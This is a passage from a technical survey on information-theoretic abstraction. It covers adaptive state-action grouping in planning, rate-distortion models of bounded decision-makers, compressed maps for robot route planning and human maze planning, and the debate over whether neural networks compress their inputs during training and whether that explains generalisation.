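where S and A are the concrete state and action, and S′ and A′ are the abstract ones. The distortion is a bisimulation distance between state-action pairs, and λ sets the price of information about actions relative to states. A version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves the problem for each β. The agent starts at a low β, plans until the rule tells it to refine, and then raises β and carries its current values over to the new groups.

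Rosas tested this on three small problems. In this version of Four Rooms, the agent must reach the centre of whichever room is the current goal. Taxi is the problem described above, without its random elements. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The table shows how much detail remained when the agent first performed optimally.

| Problem | State-action pairs | Exact homomorphism | Adaptive grouping | Adaptive: states × actions |
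|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 × 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 × 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 × 0.357 |

Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of these environments, so its figure would be 1.0 in each. The last column shows where the savings came from. In Four Rooms they came mostly from merging states. In Taxi they came mostly from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few places. In DoorKey they came from both.

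These fractions make the compression look greater than it is in bits. For the adaptive grouping, each fraction is 2 to the power of the retained information, divided by the number of state-action pairs. The 0.318 for Four Rooms corresponds to about 529 equally common pairs. Identifying one of those takes 9.0 bits, compared with 10.7 for the full set, so the agent kept about 85 per cent of the bits. The same calculation gives 77 per cent for Taxi and 71 per cent for DoorKey.

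The comparison with exact homomorphisms is also uneven, because a homomorphism preserves the value of every action, while the adaptive grouping only had to produce an optimal policy. Much of the grouping's advantage may therefore come from preserving less information, which places it lower in Li, Walsh and Littman's hierarchy.

Another test, SysAdmin, varied the size of the problem. An agent looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one at a time. Each computer is more likely to fail when its neighbours are down. A ring of N computers has 2^N states. For rings of two to seven computers, the agent reached 99 per cent of the best return while keeping a smaller fraction of the detail as the ring grew. The groups mainly reflected local patterns of failure. On average, they carried 1.20 bits about how often each pattern of three adjacent computers occurred, and 0.97 bits about the total number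 of failures. This is desirable because failures spread only between neighbours.

All these problems are small enough to list every state in a table, and Rosas calculated the distances exactly from known rewards and transition probabilities. The agent also switched groupings based on the *average* distortion, while the bound requires the worst case. An average only weakly limits the worst error: with 416 equally weighted states, as in Four Rooms, an average of 0.05 is consistent with an error of 20.8 in one state, which is more than any policy could earn there. The experiments therefore support the rule as a useful guide but don't show that the guarantee held when the agent switched. The β settings also differed by problem, ranging from 0.02 to 0.10 in Taxi and from 6 to 10 in DoorKey.

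### When the search for groups is worth its cost

An agent that knows all the rewards and transition probabilities could solve the original problem directly, and that may take less work than computing the distances between all pairs of states to find a good grouping. Rosas suggests estimating the distances from experience, and researchers have trained deep networks to do something similar.

The computation needed to group situations is easier to justify if the agent can use the grouping more than once. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a mobile device, whose makers could use powerful computers to build the groups beforehand. Walsh and colleagues propose reusing groupings across related tasks. Their method solves a sample of tasks, finds the features that matter in each one, and then, in new tasks, ignores any feature that mattered in none of them. With a large enough sample, planning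 on the reduced problem is optimal for every criterion in their ladder except merging by best action alone. With a small sample, or an unusual new task, the method may discard a feature that the agent needs.

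## Why would an agent with limited capacity form abstractions?

In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, Genewein and Braun (2013) argue that limited capacity itself leads an agent to form abstractions. An agent that cannot tailor its behaviour to every situation gives the same response to many of them, and the situations that share a response form a group. The agent therefore needs no separate clustering step, which can take more work than the grouping saves.

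### Paying for tailored behaviour

Let w be the situation, a the action and U(w,a) the utility of that action in that situation. Without looking at the situation, the agent would choose actions with default probabilities p₀(a). Looking lets it change them to p(a|w), at a cost equal to the divergence between the two. For each situation, it maximises

Σₐ p(a|w) U(w,a) − (1/β) D(p(a|w)‖p₀(a)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives probabilities proportional to p₀(a) exp(βU(w,a)). The base is e because information is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

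The best default is the one with the smallest average divergence, which is the agent's own average behaviour, p(a) = Σ p(w) p(a|w). The average divergence is then the mutual information between situation and action, so the whole problem is to maximise

(expected utility) − (1/β) I(W;A),

and the solution is

p(a|w) = p(a) exp(βU(w,a)) / N(w),

where N(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is rate-distortion theory with lost utility as the distortion, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves it. The factor p(a) produces the grouping. An action that works in several situations becomes common, which makes it cheaper in all of them.

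Genewein and Braun's smallest example has two equally likely tasks, and the agent always knows which one it faces. We can think of the tasks as dressing for a hot day and dressing for a cold one. The table lists the figures for the hot day first.

| | Utility | Choice at β = 100 | Choice at β = 2 | Choice at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer clothes | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0 / 0 |
| Winter clothes | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.12 / 0.88 | 0 / 0 |
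| Layers | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Information about the day, I(W;A) | – | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Expected utility | – | 1 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

At β = 1 the agent wears layers every day, although it can tell hot days from cold ones. If it used only summer and winter clothes, its best trade-off would be an expected utility of 0.73 minus an information penalty of 0.11, or 0.62. Layers give 0.7 with no penalty. The agent switches to layers at 1/β ≈ 0.55, where the information in its behaviour drops abruptly from 0.41 bits to zero.

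Limited capacity leads to a *useful* abstraction only if some action works tolerably well across the situations being grouped. If layers were worth less than 0.5, for example, the agent would never wear them, and its choice between summer and winter clothes would become more random as β fell.

A second example, in which the agent colours cells on a three-by-three grid, shows which tasks it groups first. The first task gives one point per coloured cell, provided that at least one row and one column stay white. The second gives four points for any pattern with exactly four coloured cells. The third gives one point per coloured cell if the number of coloured cells is even. At β = 10 the agent treats the first two tasks as one. It loses no utility by doing so, because it uses only the nine of the 126 four-cell patterns that also score the maximum in the first task. At β = 0.1 it uses four-cell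 patterns for the third task too, and scores only four of the eight points available there.

Both examples involve single decisions. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* that rate-distortion theory fits less closely in longer tasks, where the agent's behaviour affects both the values and the situations. Grouping situations by the response they get is the loosest of the five standards for merging states, and the one that can mislead an agent while it is still learning.

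### Choosing what to learn

Genewein and Braun's agent already knows the value of every action, but an agent that has to learn those values is limited by how much information it can gather. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) study this limit in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly picks one of many actions with unknown average rewards, and its choices don't affect later situations. A standard method, Thompson sampling, draws one possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. When there are very many actions, an agent using this method spends most of its time trying new ones.

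Arumugam and Van Roy let the agent aim for something easier than the best action A*. Its *learning target* Ã is an action that depends on the unknown environment E, and the agent looks for the target that solves

R(D) = the minimum of I(E;Ã) over targets for which the average of (r(A*) − r(Ã))² is at most D.

Here r(a) is the average reward of action a, so D limits how much performance the agent may give up. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, each equally likely to be the best. Identifying the best one takes 9.97 bits, but identifying a target drawn at random from the best hundred takes only log₂(1,000/100) = 3.32 bits. With a million actions, identifying the best one takes 19.9 bits, while a target drawn at random from the best tenth still takes 3.32.

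In practice the designer sets a price β on lost performance, and the agent recomputes its target with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm at every step as its beliefs change. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. With a suitable β, the expected regret over T steps satisfies

regret ≤ 2√(Γ T I(E;Ã)) + 2Tε

for every possible target Ã. The constant Γ limits the squared regret that the agent incurs per unit of information gained, and ε is the target's typical (root-mean-square) shortfall in reward. The first term is the cost of learning the target and the second is the cost of settling for it. In the example with 1,000 actions, aiming for the best hundred cuts the first term by 42 per cent if Γ stays the same. The second term grows in proportion to time, so an easy target suits a short task better than a long one.

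The experiments used up to 250 actions. At low β the agent behaved almost at random, and at high β it behaved like Thompson sampling. Some values in between led it to a good-enough action sooner than Thompson sampling did and, more surprisingly, others led it to the best action sooner. Arumugam and Van Roy's explanation is that if the tolerated loss is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best actions, the agent must still find the best one, but its targets along the way require fewer bits. They found these values of β by trying many. A rule that adjusted β automatically helped a lot when rewards were wins or losses, but only slightly when they were noisy numbers.

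### Learning only the parts of a model that affect value

An agent in a Markov decision process has much more to learn, because it needs to know where its actions lead. To model its surroundings exactly, a robot would have to learn a lot of physics. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) presents value-equivalent sampling, a method that compresses the model itself. It looks for a simplified model M̃ that shares as few bits as possible with the true model M while keeping the distortion below a limit. One version defines distortion as the largest squared difference between the two models' optimal action values, so leaving out details that never change those values adds no distortion.

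In a variant of the paper's illustration, an agent plays a thousand games at once, and each move applies to all of them. The first game gives a reward of at most 1/2 per step, the second at most 1/4, the third at most 1/8, and so on. If the agent ignores every game after the seventh, it loses at most 1/128 in reward per step. Ordinary posterior sampling, the counterpart of Thompson sampling for these problems, would keep trying to learn all thousand games.

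For an agent that can acquire only R units of information, the bound over N episodes of L steps is

regret ≤ √(Γ N R) + 2N(L + 1)√D(R),

where D(R) is the smallest distortion possible with R. More capacity raises the first term, since there is more to learn, and lowers the second. A model that has to give correct values under every policy is harder to learn than one that only has to give the optimal values. With a finite number of states, the bound for the first grows in proportion to that number and the bound for the second with its square root. These results assume that a finite Γ exists, which Arumugam and Van Roy do not prove, and they leave open how to run the method on large problems.

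### Maps that are fine only where it matters

Robots that plan routes face a similar limit, because searching a detailed map takes time. Many earlier planners kept fine detail near the vehicle and coarsened the rest. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras call this definition of relevance somewhat arbitrary in *A Linear Programming Approach for Resource-Aware Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (2022). In *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints* (2020), they had already derived the level of detail from the information bottleneck.

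The map is a grid in which each cell has some probability of containing an obstacle. The input X is a cell, the target Y is whether that cell is occupied, and the representation Z is the square that contains the cell. The planner starts with one large square and can split any square into four. Splitting a block of two clear and two blocked cells adds 1 bit of information about occupancy and 2 bits about location, so it is worthwhile when β is above 2. Splitting a block of four clear cells is never worthwhile. The algorithm also looks ahead, because a split that provides no information about occupancy sometimes allows a later split that does.

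On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with 200 random pairs of start and goal, the planner first found a route guaranteed to be passable when the map had, on average, 15 to 18 per cent of the original number of cells. When the map had about 70 per cent, the route's cost was within 30 per cent of the best. Part of that excess arises because the cost of a coarse route includes every small cell in the squares it crosses. Larsson and colleagues also prove that raising β never increases the cost of the best route.

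Larsson, Asgharivaskasi and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Abstraction of Semantic Octree Models for Integrated Perception and Planning*, applied a three-dimensional version to an outdoor environment. They marked paved road as relevant and explicitly penalized information about grass and trees. The resulting map kept road areas in fine detail and merged much of the vegetation. In a related planning test of 50 searches, a planner using the compressed map found the best route about 10 per cent faster on average than one using points spread evenly over the ground, and its planning times varied 60 per cent less. The gain in average speed is modest, and the designer still had to specify which kinds of terrain mattered.

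### What people leave out of a maze

People also seem to simplify a problem before they solve it. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked 161 participants to steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles that were visible throughout. Participants then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

The model behind the experiment chooses a subset c of the obstacles, plans as if the others did not exist, and then tries the plan in the real maze. It maximises

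(utility of the plan in the real maze) − (number of obstacles in c).

Each step reduces utility by one unit, so considering an obstacle is worthwhile if doing so saves more than one step. Ho and colleagues sorted the 84 obstacles by whether the model gave each more than a 50% chance of inclusion, and again by whether average awareness of each was above the midpoint of the scale. The two sortings agreed more often than expected by chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶).

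Ho and colleagues used a second set of mazes to test whether people simply remember whatever lay near their route. These mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but decisive in choosing it, and 78 new participants had to say which of two obstacles had really been there. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence. Two control groups saw the same layouts without planning: 88 people looked at them for as long as the planners had, and 80 followed a trail of crumbs along a planner's route. Their answers did not fully account for what the planners remembered. In another version, participants had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, and the model predicted which ones they inspected and for how long. Ho and colleagues also compared a version of their model that lets the subset change during planning with ten other explanations, including distance from the route and side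 effects of ordinary search. On each of the nine measures, removing their model worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

This is strong evidence that people plan with selected parts of a problem, but not that they minimise mutual information. The model's penalty is a count of obstacles, so each obstacle adds one unit however predictable its position is. A penalty based on mutual information would be small for an obstacle that hardly ever moved.

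The study also doesn't explain how people find a good subset. Ho and colleagues computed the answer by planning with all 128 subsets of each maze's obstacles, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a process that requires less computation. The planner starts simulating with very little in mind, looks where the simulation is heading, and adds an object only when it finds one there. Their model makes useful predictions while representing a small subset of the objects.

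### Are bits the right cost?

Mutual information can be a poor guide to the resources that an agent uses. Under the rule "press the left button if this 300-digit number is prime", the response carries at most one bit about the number, but working it out takes a lot of arithmetic. A copy of a random 20-digit number carries about 66 bits and is easy to produce. Mutual information can also understate how much memory an agent needs. It is an average, so a special response to a situation that arises one time in a thousand adds only about 0.011 bits to I(W;A), yet the agent has to store that response as securely as any other. Genewein and Braun also acknowledge that their framework omits the resources needed to find the default p(a).

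One reply is that more bits can mean more time. Suppose the agent draws actions from its default and rejects some of them so that the accepted actions have the right probabilities. On a hot day at β = 100, half of the outfits it draws are winter clothes, so it needs two draws on average. In general, the average number of draws is at least 2 to the power of the divergence in bits, so each extra bit doubles this lower bound. The bound applies to agents that search by sampling, and they may need more draws than the bound. At β = 2, the agent needs 1.76 draws on average, while the bound is 1.39.

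Another reply derives a measure of the effort of deliberation from simpler assumptions. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* treats deliberation as a series of small transfers of probability between options, and requires only that each transfer increase the measure. Kullback–Leibler divergence meets this requirement, but so do many other measures. The result supports the general approach but weakens the case for mutual information in particular.

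Measuring an agent's limits in bits is easier to justify when the bottleneck is information itself. Genewein and Braun point out that a noisy signal or a small sample limits mutual information no matter how much computing power the agent has.

The basic argument for abstraction is the same whether the limited resource is time, memory or energy. In the clothing example, telling the days apart raises utility from 0.7 to 1, so if using the resource to do so subtracted a fixed amount greater than 0.3, the agent would do better to wear layers every day. The type of resource does affect which situations merge and at what point, so predicting those details requires measuring how much of the resource is used. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras timed the whole process for their grid maps, including building the abstraction. On each of the three grid sizes, some levels of compression saved time compared with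 searching the full map. They warn that on some real problems the abstraction would take longer to build than it saved.

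## Do networks forget their inputs as they learn, and is that why they generalise?

Genewein and Braun's agent compresses because its designer penalised it for using information. Ordinary training includes no such penalty and only adjusts a neural network until it gives the right answers on examples. Some researchers nevertheless proposed that networks compress their inputs as they train, and that this is why they generalise, or do well on new data. Researchers debated this proposal mostly from 2015 to 2020, using networks that were tiny by today's standards. More recent studies either use networks in which information can be measured reliably or measure something else.

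The neurons of a typical network form layers. Each nearon adds up the outputs of the layer before it, multiplied by adjustable weights, and applies a fixed function, called an activation function, to the sum. If one layer loses information about the target, no later layer can recover it, by the data processing inequality. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed plotting each layer on the information plane, with I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) as its coordinates. They argued that a good network's layers should lie close to the bottleneck curve.

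Tishby and Zaslavsky based their case for compression on sampling error. An estimate of I(Z;Y) from n examples can be wrong by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of codes, about 2^I(X;Z), and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Each extra bit kept about the input therefore doubles the possible error, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", which is stronger than the argument allows, because a network can generalise well even when the lack of compression makes this guarantee weak.

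### Fitting first, then compression

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured the paths of layers in real networks, where Tishby and Zaslavsky had only sketched a hypothetical one. Their networks classified patterns of 12 yes-or-no inputs. The 4,096 possible patterns are equally likely, so the input has 12 bits of entropy. A symmetry in the labelling rule sorts the patterns into 64 groups, so a minimal sufficient representation needs at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

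The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 and used the activation function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. They computed both kinds of information for every layer throughout training, in 50 networks with different random starting weights.

With 85 per cent of the patterns as training data, the layers gained information about the label over the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data. Over the following thousands of epochs, their information about the input, I(X;Z), fell while their information about the label mostly kept rising. These periods became known as the fitting phase and the compression phase.

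Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each weight change from a small batch of examples. At first, different batches gave similar estimates. After about 350 epochs, the networks made few errors, the differences between batches outweighed the average change, and the weights began to wander almost at random. They argued that this wandering spreads the weights over all the settings that keep the error low, which leaves the layers with as little information about the input as the low error allows.

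They also used this to explain why depth helps. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) had not learned the task well after 10,000 epochs, while one with six had done so within 400. By their calculation, random wandering compresses far faster in several small steps than in one large step.

When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the layers lost a significant amount of information about the labels during the compression phase. They attributed the overfitting in these networks largely to compression, which complicates its link with generalisation.

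### Changing the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested the claims that training has two phases, that compression causes generalisation, and that noisy training causes compression. They concluded that none of these claims holds in general. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one, the compression phase disappeared but the networks still generalised.

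This happens because tanh squeezes large sums into the same bin. Suppose two inputs give a neuron sums of 1 and 2. The tanh outputs are 0.762 and 0.964, which fall in different bins. If training doubles the weights, the sums become 2 and 4 and the outputs become 0.964 and 0.999. Both now fall in the top bin, which starts at 0.933, so the binned information drops. With ReLU, the outputs would go from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, which are further apart.

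Saxe and colleagues also compared stochastic training with training on the whole dataset at every step, an experiment that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) describe in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. Tanh networks still compressed their inputs under full-dataset training, which has no variation between batches, so compression didn't require the weights to wander randomly. In tasks where only some inputs mattered, hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant ones while the networks were fitting the data, but the total information about the input could keep rising.

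*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) quotes a heated reply from the exchange on the public review site OpenReview: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The choice of bins for this estimate is less obvious for ReLU than for tanh, because ReLU has no upper limit. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes bins that adjust to the activity of each layer. With these bins, some ReLU networks appeared to compress, but only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

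### When the true value never changes

The deeper problem was that neither side had plotted mutual information. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that an ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Tanh also gives different outputs for different sums, and mutual information treats two different outputs as fully distinct however close together they are.

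I(X;Z) is therefore infinite if the input varies continuously. If the input is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, almost any setting of the weights gives each pattern its own code, even in a layer of two neurons, so the true I(X;Z) is 12 bits before, during and after training. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the binned calculation with ever smaller bins, and the curve flattened out at 12 bits. ReLU is a partial exception because it turns all negative sums into zero, so it can give some inputs exactly the same code.

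The binned estimate measures how tightly the outputs cluster. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes. The estimate is 2 bits if each class forms a tight cluster inside its own bin, 9 bits if every point has its own bin, and zero if all the points share one bin. Moving the points closer together has the same effect as widening the bins, and neither changes the true information as long as the points stay distinct.

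Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden neuron to make the information finite. Their simplest example is a single tanh neuron with four possible inputs: −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs coincide and carry no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart and the information rises towards 2 bits. The three outputs from the first class then approach the lower limit of tanh one after another. Once the noise makes them indistinguishable, the information falls to 0.81 bits, because the output now identifies only the input's class.

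They then trained noisy versions of the 12-input network. The tanh version compressed and classified 97 per cent of new patterns correctly. Another version had a constraint on its weights that made neurons less likely to reach their extreme values. It showed no compression apart from small early fluctuations, and its accuracy was 98 per cent. The first version's loss on new data began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two of its layers were compressing, but the constrained version's loss did not rise.

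This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated networks, because Goldfeld and colleagues changed something that controls clustering. But the constraint may have helped for other reasons, and a difference of one percentage point on a small artificial task is weak evidence. The experiment does show that a network can generalise well without a compression phase.

Networks can also be invertible by design, so that the input can be reconstructed exactly from a hidden layer. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that such architectures do not compress in the information-theoretic sense. Losing information in the hidden layers therefore cannot explain any success they have on new data.

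Geiger's survey covers 20 studies that placed classifiers on the information plane. The studies used different networks, activation functions and estimators, and reached different conclusions about whether compression occurs. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one, and concludes that a network's representation does not seem to need to be minimal.

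Clustering may still matter. When a network moves all pictures of a cat close together, it produces a practical abstraction, because a later layer with limited precision cannot use the remaining differences. Unlike ordinary mutual information, Xu and colleagues' V-information can detect that change.

### Running out of samples

Rounding a network's outputs to a few values makes its information finite, but researchers must still estimate that information from a limited number of examples. The usual "plug-in" method counts how often each pattern of outputs occurs in N examples and puts those frequencies into the entropy formula. N examples can produce at most N different patterns, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N.

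With 10,000 images, the entropy estimate cannot exceed 13.3 bits. Suppose a layer has 20 independent neurons, each on half the time and off the rest, so its true entropy is 20 bits. If training reduced this to 16 bits, the estimate would hardly change.

The method fails well before it reaches the limit. With 13 binary neurons there are 8,192 equally likely patterns, and about 30 per cent of them would never appear in 10,000 images. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) uses a theoretical result that the number of samples should be at least about (k/log₂ k)² for k possible patterns. Ten binary neurons have 1,024 possible patterns and so need about (1,024/10)² ≈ 10,500 samples, which means 10,000 images are roughly enough. The roughly 800 input patterns held back from training in the 12-input task are enough for seven neurons.

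They checked this on simulated data whose entropy they knew. With 1,000 samples, the estimates began to fall below the true value at about seven neurons and eventually levelled off at 10 bits. Many earlier studies went far beyond this range. One used 60,000 images to measure layers of 20 binary neurons, which have about a million possible patterns. Lorenzen and colleagues studied networks whose neurons each took one of 256 values. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated that a reliable estimate for eight such neurons would take about 10³⁵ samples.

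Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had avoided sampling error by using all 4,096 possible inputs, but their use of bins caused a different problem.

### 375 networks with finite information

Nothnagel and Geiger trained networks in which each neuron they measured outputs only 0 or 1. The information a layer of these neurons has about the input equals the entropy of the layer's output pattern, which is at most one bit per neuron. They ran 125 experiments three times each, for a total of 375 networks, and trained every network for 3,000 epochs. The tasks were the 12-input problem, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Many of the experiments varied weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights and is often used to limit overfitting.

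They measured compression as the drop in I(X;Z) from its peak during training to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the peak. A layer that peaked at 8 bits and averaged 6 over those last epochs would score 25 per cent. Most experiments scored at least that much. Compression is therefore common in these networks, and this time it is a real loss of information rather than an artefact of binning.

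One MNIST network with an accuracy of 96.8 per cent ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits in its last hidden layer. This suggests that the layer had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit, which is close to a minimal sufficient representation. On CIFAR-10, a network with an accuracy of only 53.3 per cent compressed early, before it had gained much label information. In both networks I(X;Z) was highest at the first epoch, probably because random starting weights turn different images into scattered patterns of 0s and 1s. It therefore lacked the initial rise that researchers had seen in binned networks.

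Nothnagel and Geiger tested whether compression goes with better performance by computing rank correlations between the information a layer retained at the end of training and the network's accuracy on held-out data. A positive value means that networks that compressed less were more accurate. The table shows the correlations for the last hidden layer in five network designs.

| Network design | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
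|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.761 | −0.360 | – |
| LeNet5, a small image network | −0.573 | −0.286 (not significant) | −0.642 |
| Layers of 50, 10 and 10 neurons | 0.378 | 0.768 | – |
| "Bottleneck", with an adjustable narrow layer near the end | 0.682 | 0.857 | – |
| "Hourglass", with an adjustable narrow layer in the middle | 0.782 | 0.604 | – |

Across layers with enough samples for a reliable estimate, ten correlations were significantly positive, four significantly negative, and three not significant. The sign depended more on the design than on the images, since each design in the table that was tested on both MNIST and FashionMNIST had the same sign for both. If compression itself produced generalisation, all the correlations should be negative.

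Nothnagel and Geiger argue that a representation can lose information either by shedding irrelevant detail or by becoming uninformative about the task. The second happens when a network underfits, meaning that it has not learned even its training data well. When they strengthened weight decay in the 50–10–10 design on FashionMNIST, information and accuracy first rose together, then fell together once weight decay passed a certain strength, so the most compressed networks were among the least accurate.

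The highest correlation, 0.857, probably has an even simpler cause. In the bottleneck design, one layer had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 neurons. Two binary neurons can produce only four patterns, so a network with a two-neuron layer can assign at most four of the ten clothing labels and cannot exceed 40 per cent accuracy. Widening the layer raises both the information and the accuracy. The correlation shows that removing necessary information lowers accuracy, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing detail that the task doesn't need.

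The negative correlations don't clearly support the theory either. In the design with the correlation of −0.761, stronger weight decay increased the information retained and reduced accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger call the increase surprising and leave it for future study. Weight decay affects much else in a network, so something other than the change in information may have reduced accuracy. The study also covers only the narrowest layers of small networks.

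A better test of whether compression causes generalisation would change compression directly. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) comes closer to this by adding a bottleneck layer to a network that predicts the next step of a time series. Each series had ten dimensions but came from a three-dimensional system seen from a random angle. The network with the bottleneck could predict series from new angles and from systems absent from its training, whereas the network without it fitted the training data but failed at both.

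However, the layer's narrowness does not explain this result, because predictions were best when the "bottleneck" had ten neurons, as many as the input had dimensions. The bottleneck was also the layer that learned a representation, while most of the rest of the network kept fixed random weights. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for the value of learning a representation than for the value of discarding information.

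### Does a new measure rescue the theory?

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, keep the idea of a compression phase but redefine complexity in terms of synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. They argue that functions which combine features in this way are less sensitive to noise in any one feature, and so generalise better.

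Let X₁ to X_m be the input features, X₋ᵢ all of them except Xᵢ, and Q a variable built from the network's predictions and the true labels, with extra weight on pairs that occur together more often than chance would produce. Complexity is then

(1/2m) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)].

The sum is high if single features, or all the features but one, reveal the output, and low if the output depends on all the features together.

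Westphal and colleagues repeated the 12-input experiment with tanh, ReLU and three other activation functions. The original measure showed compression only for tanh, while the new one showed it for all five. The new measure also fell during training in small networks that learned sums, products and polynomials, and in ResNets, a family of deep image networks, trained on CIFAR-10.

These results depend partly on the estimator. The main experiments binned the data. A second method, which smooths the data instead, again showed compression for all five activation functions but no interpretable pattern for the ResNets. With a third method, the original measure often showed compression too, the new measure often rose again late in training, and the ResNet results were still uninterpretable.

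Sampling probably distorts the information estimates for the ResNets. Westphal and colleagues reduced each image to 50 features and estimated the information from 5,000 images with 30 bins. If the bins apply to each feature separately, 49 features have 30⁴⁹ possible combinations, and nearly every image has a unique one. The features would then appear to determine the output completely, whatever the network had learned.

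Even with perfect estimates, the new measure would depend on which features describe the input, so it would not measure how much information the network keeps about that input. Suppose the shape label for the eight objects is always right and a network predicts it perfectly. With shape, colour and position as the features, the complexity is 0.5 bits. Replacing shape with the scrambled feature "red square or blue circle", which reveals the shape only in combination with colour, lowers the complexity to 0.17 bits, although the network's output still carries exactly 1 bit about the object.

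The formula does not include the hidden layers, so two networks with the same predictions get the same score, even if one keeps only the label in its hidden layers and the other keeps a full copy of the input. Westphal and colleagues prove that, when predictions are perfect, their objective is never lower than the original one, because the new complexity cannot exceed the information in the hidden layer. A network can therefore get a low score even if its hidden layer retains all the information in the input.

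The new measure thus replaces the original theory, and it may help predict generalisation. Westphal and colleagues trained ResNets of eight depths on randomly cropped and flipped images, and estimated how much of each network's output depended on the interaction between the image and those changes. Networks with more of this dependence had smaller generalisation gaps (correlation −0.79). But the networks also differed in depth, and this test measured synergy between images and random changes, not the input-feature complexity that they tracked during training.

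### What each layer passes on

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi took a more practical approach to much larger networks in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026). They asked how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. They studied nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All nine are convolutional: each layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image.

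For each layer, they took small patches of its input from 40,000 images and fitted the linear decoder that best reconstructs the patches from the filters' outputs. They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Recoverability is the share of the variation in those patches that the decoder reproduces. It is closer to V-information than to Shannon information, because it counts only what a linear decoder can extract.

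In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position. This fall alone doesn't show that training causes forgetting, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs may lose detail whatever its weights. The best general predictor of recoverability was the number of independent directions in which the patches vary, relative to the number of filters.

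Spiridonov and colleagues therefore replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and measured again. They made 13 comparisons, four of them on networks trained on smaller image collections. In ten of the 13, the trained weights preserved less of the input on average than random weights did. But the average differences were mostly small, ranging from −0.103 to +0.039. In ResNet50, a network with 50 layers, the average difference was −0.003.

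A small average can hide larger effects that cancel out. When Spiridonov and colleagues gave random weights the same share of active neurons as the trained ones, the input became harder to recover in all 13 networks. When they copied the input directions that the trained weights respond to, it became easier to recover in 11. Training therefore seems to make layers lose detail through the share of neurons that are active and preserve it through the directions they respond to.

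This evidence comes from realistic networks, but it concerns single patches. Neighbouring patches overlap, so detail that the decoder cannot recover from one position may survive in the outputs at the next. Four layers of ResNet50 each turn patches of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs. But each patch covers nine positions with 128 numbers each, so a layer that applies its filters at every position outputs as many numbers as it receives. Poor recovery from single positions therefore does not prove that such a layer has lost information about the whole image.

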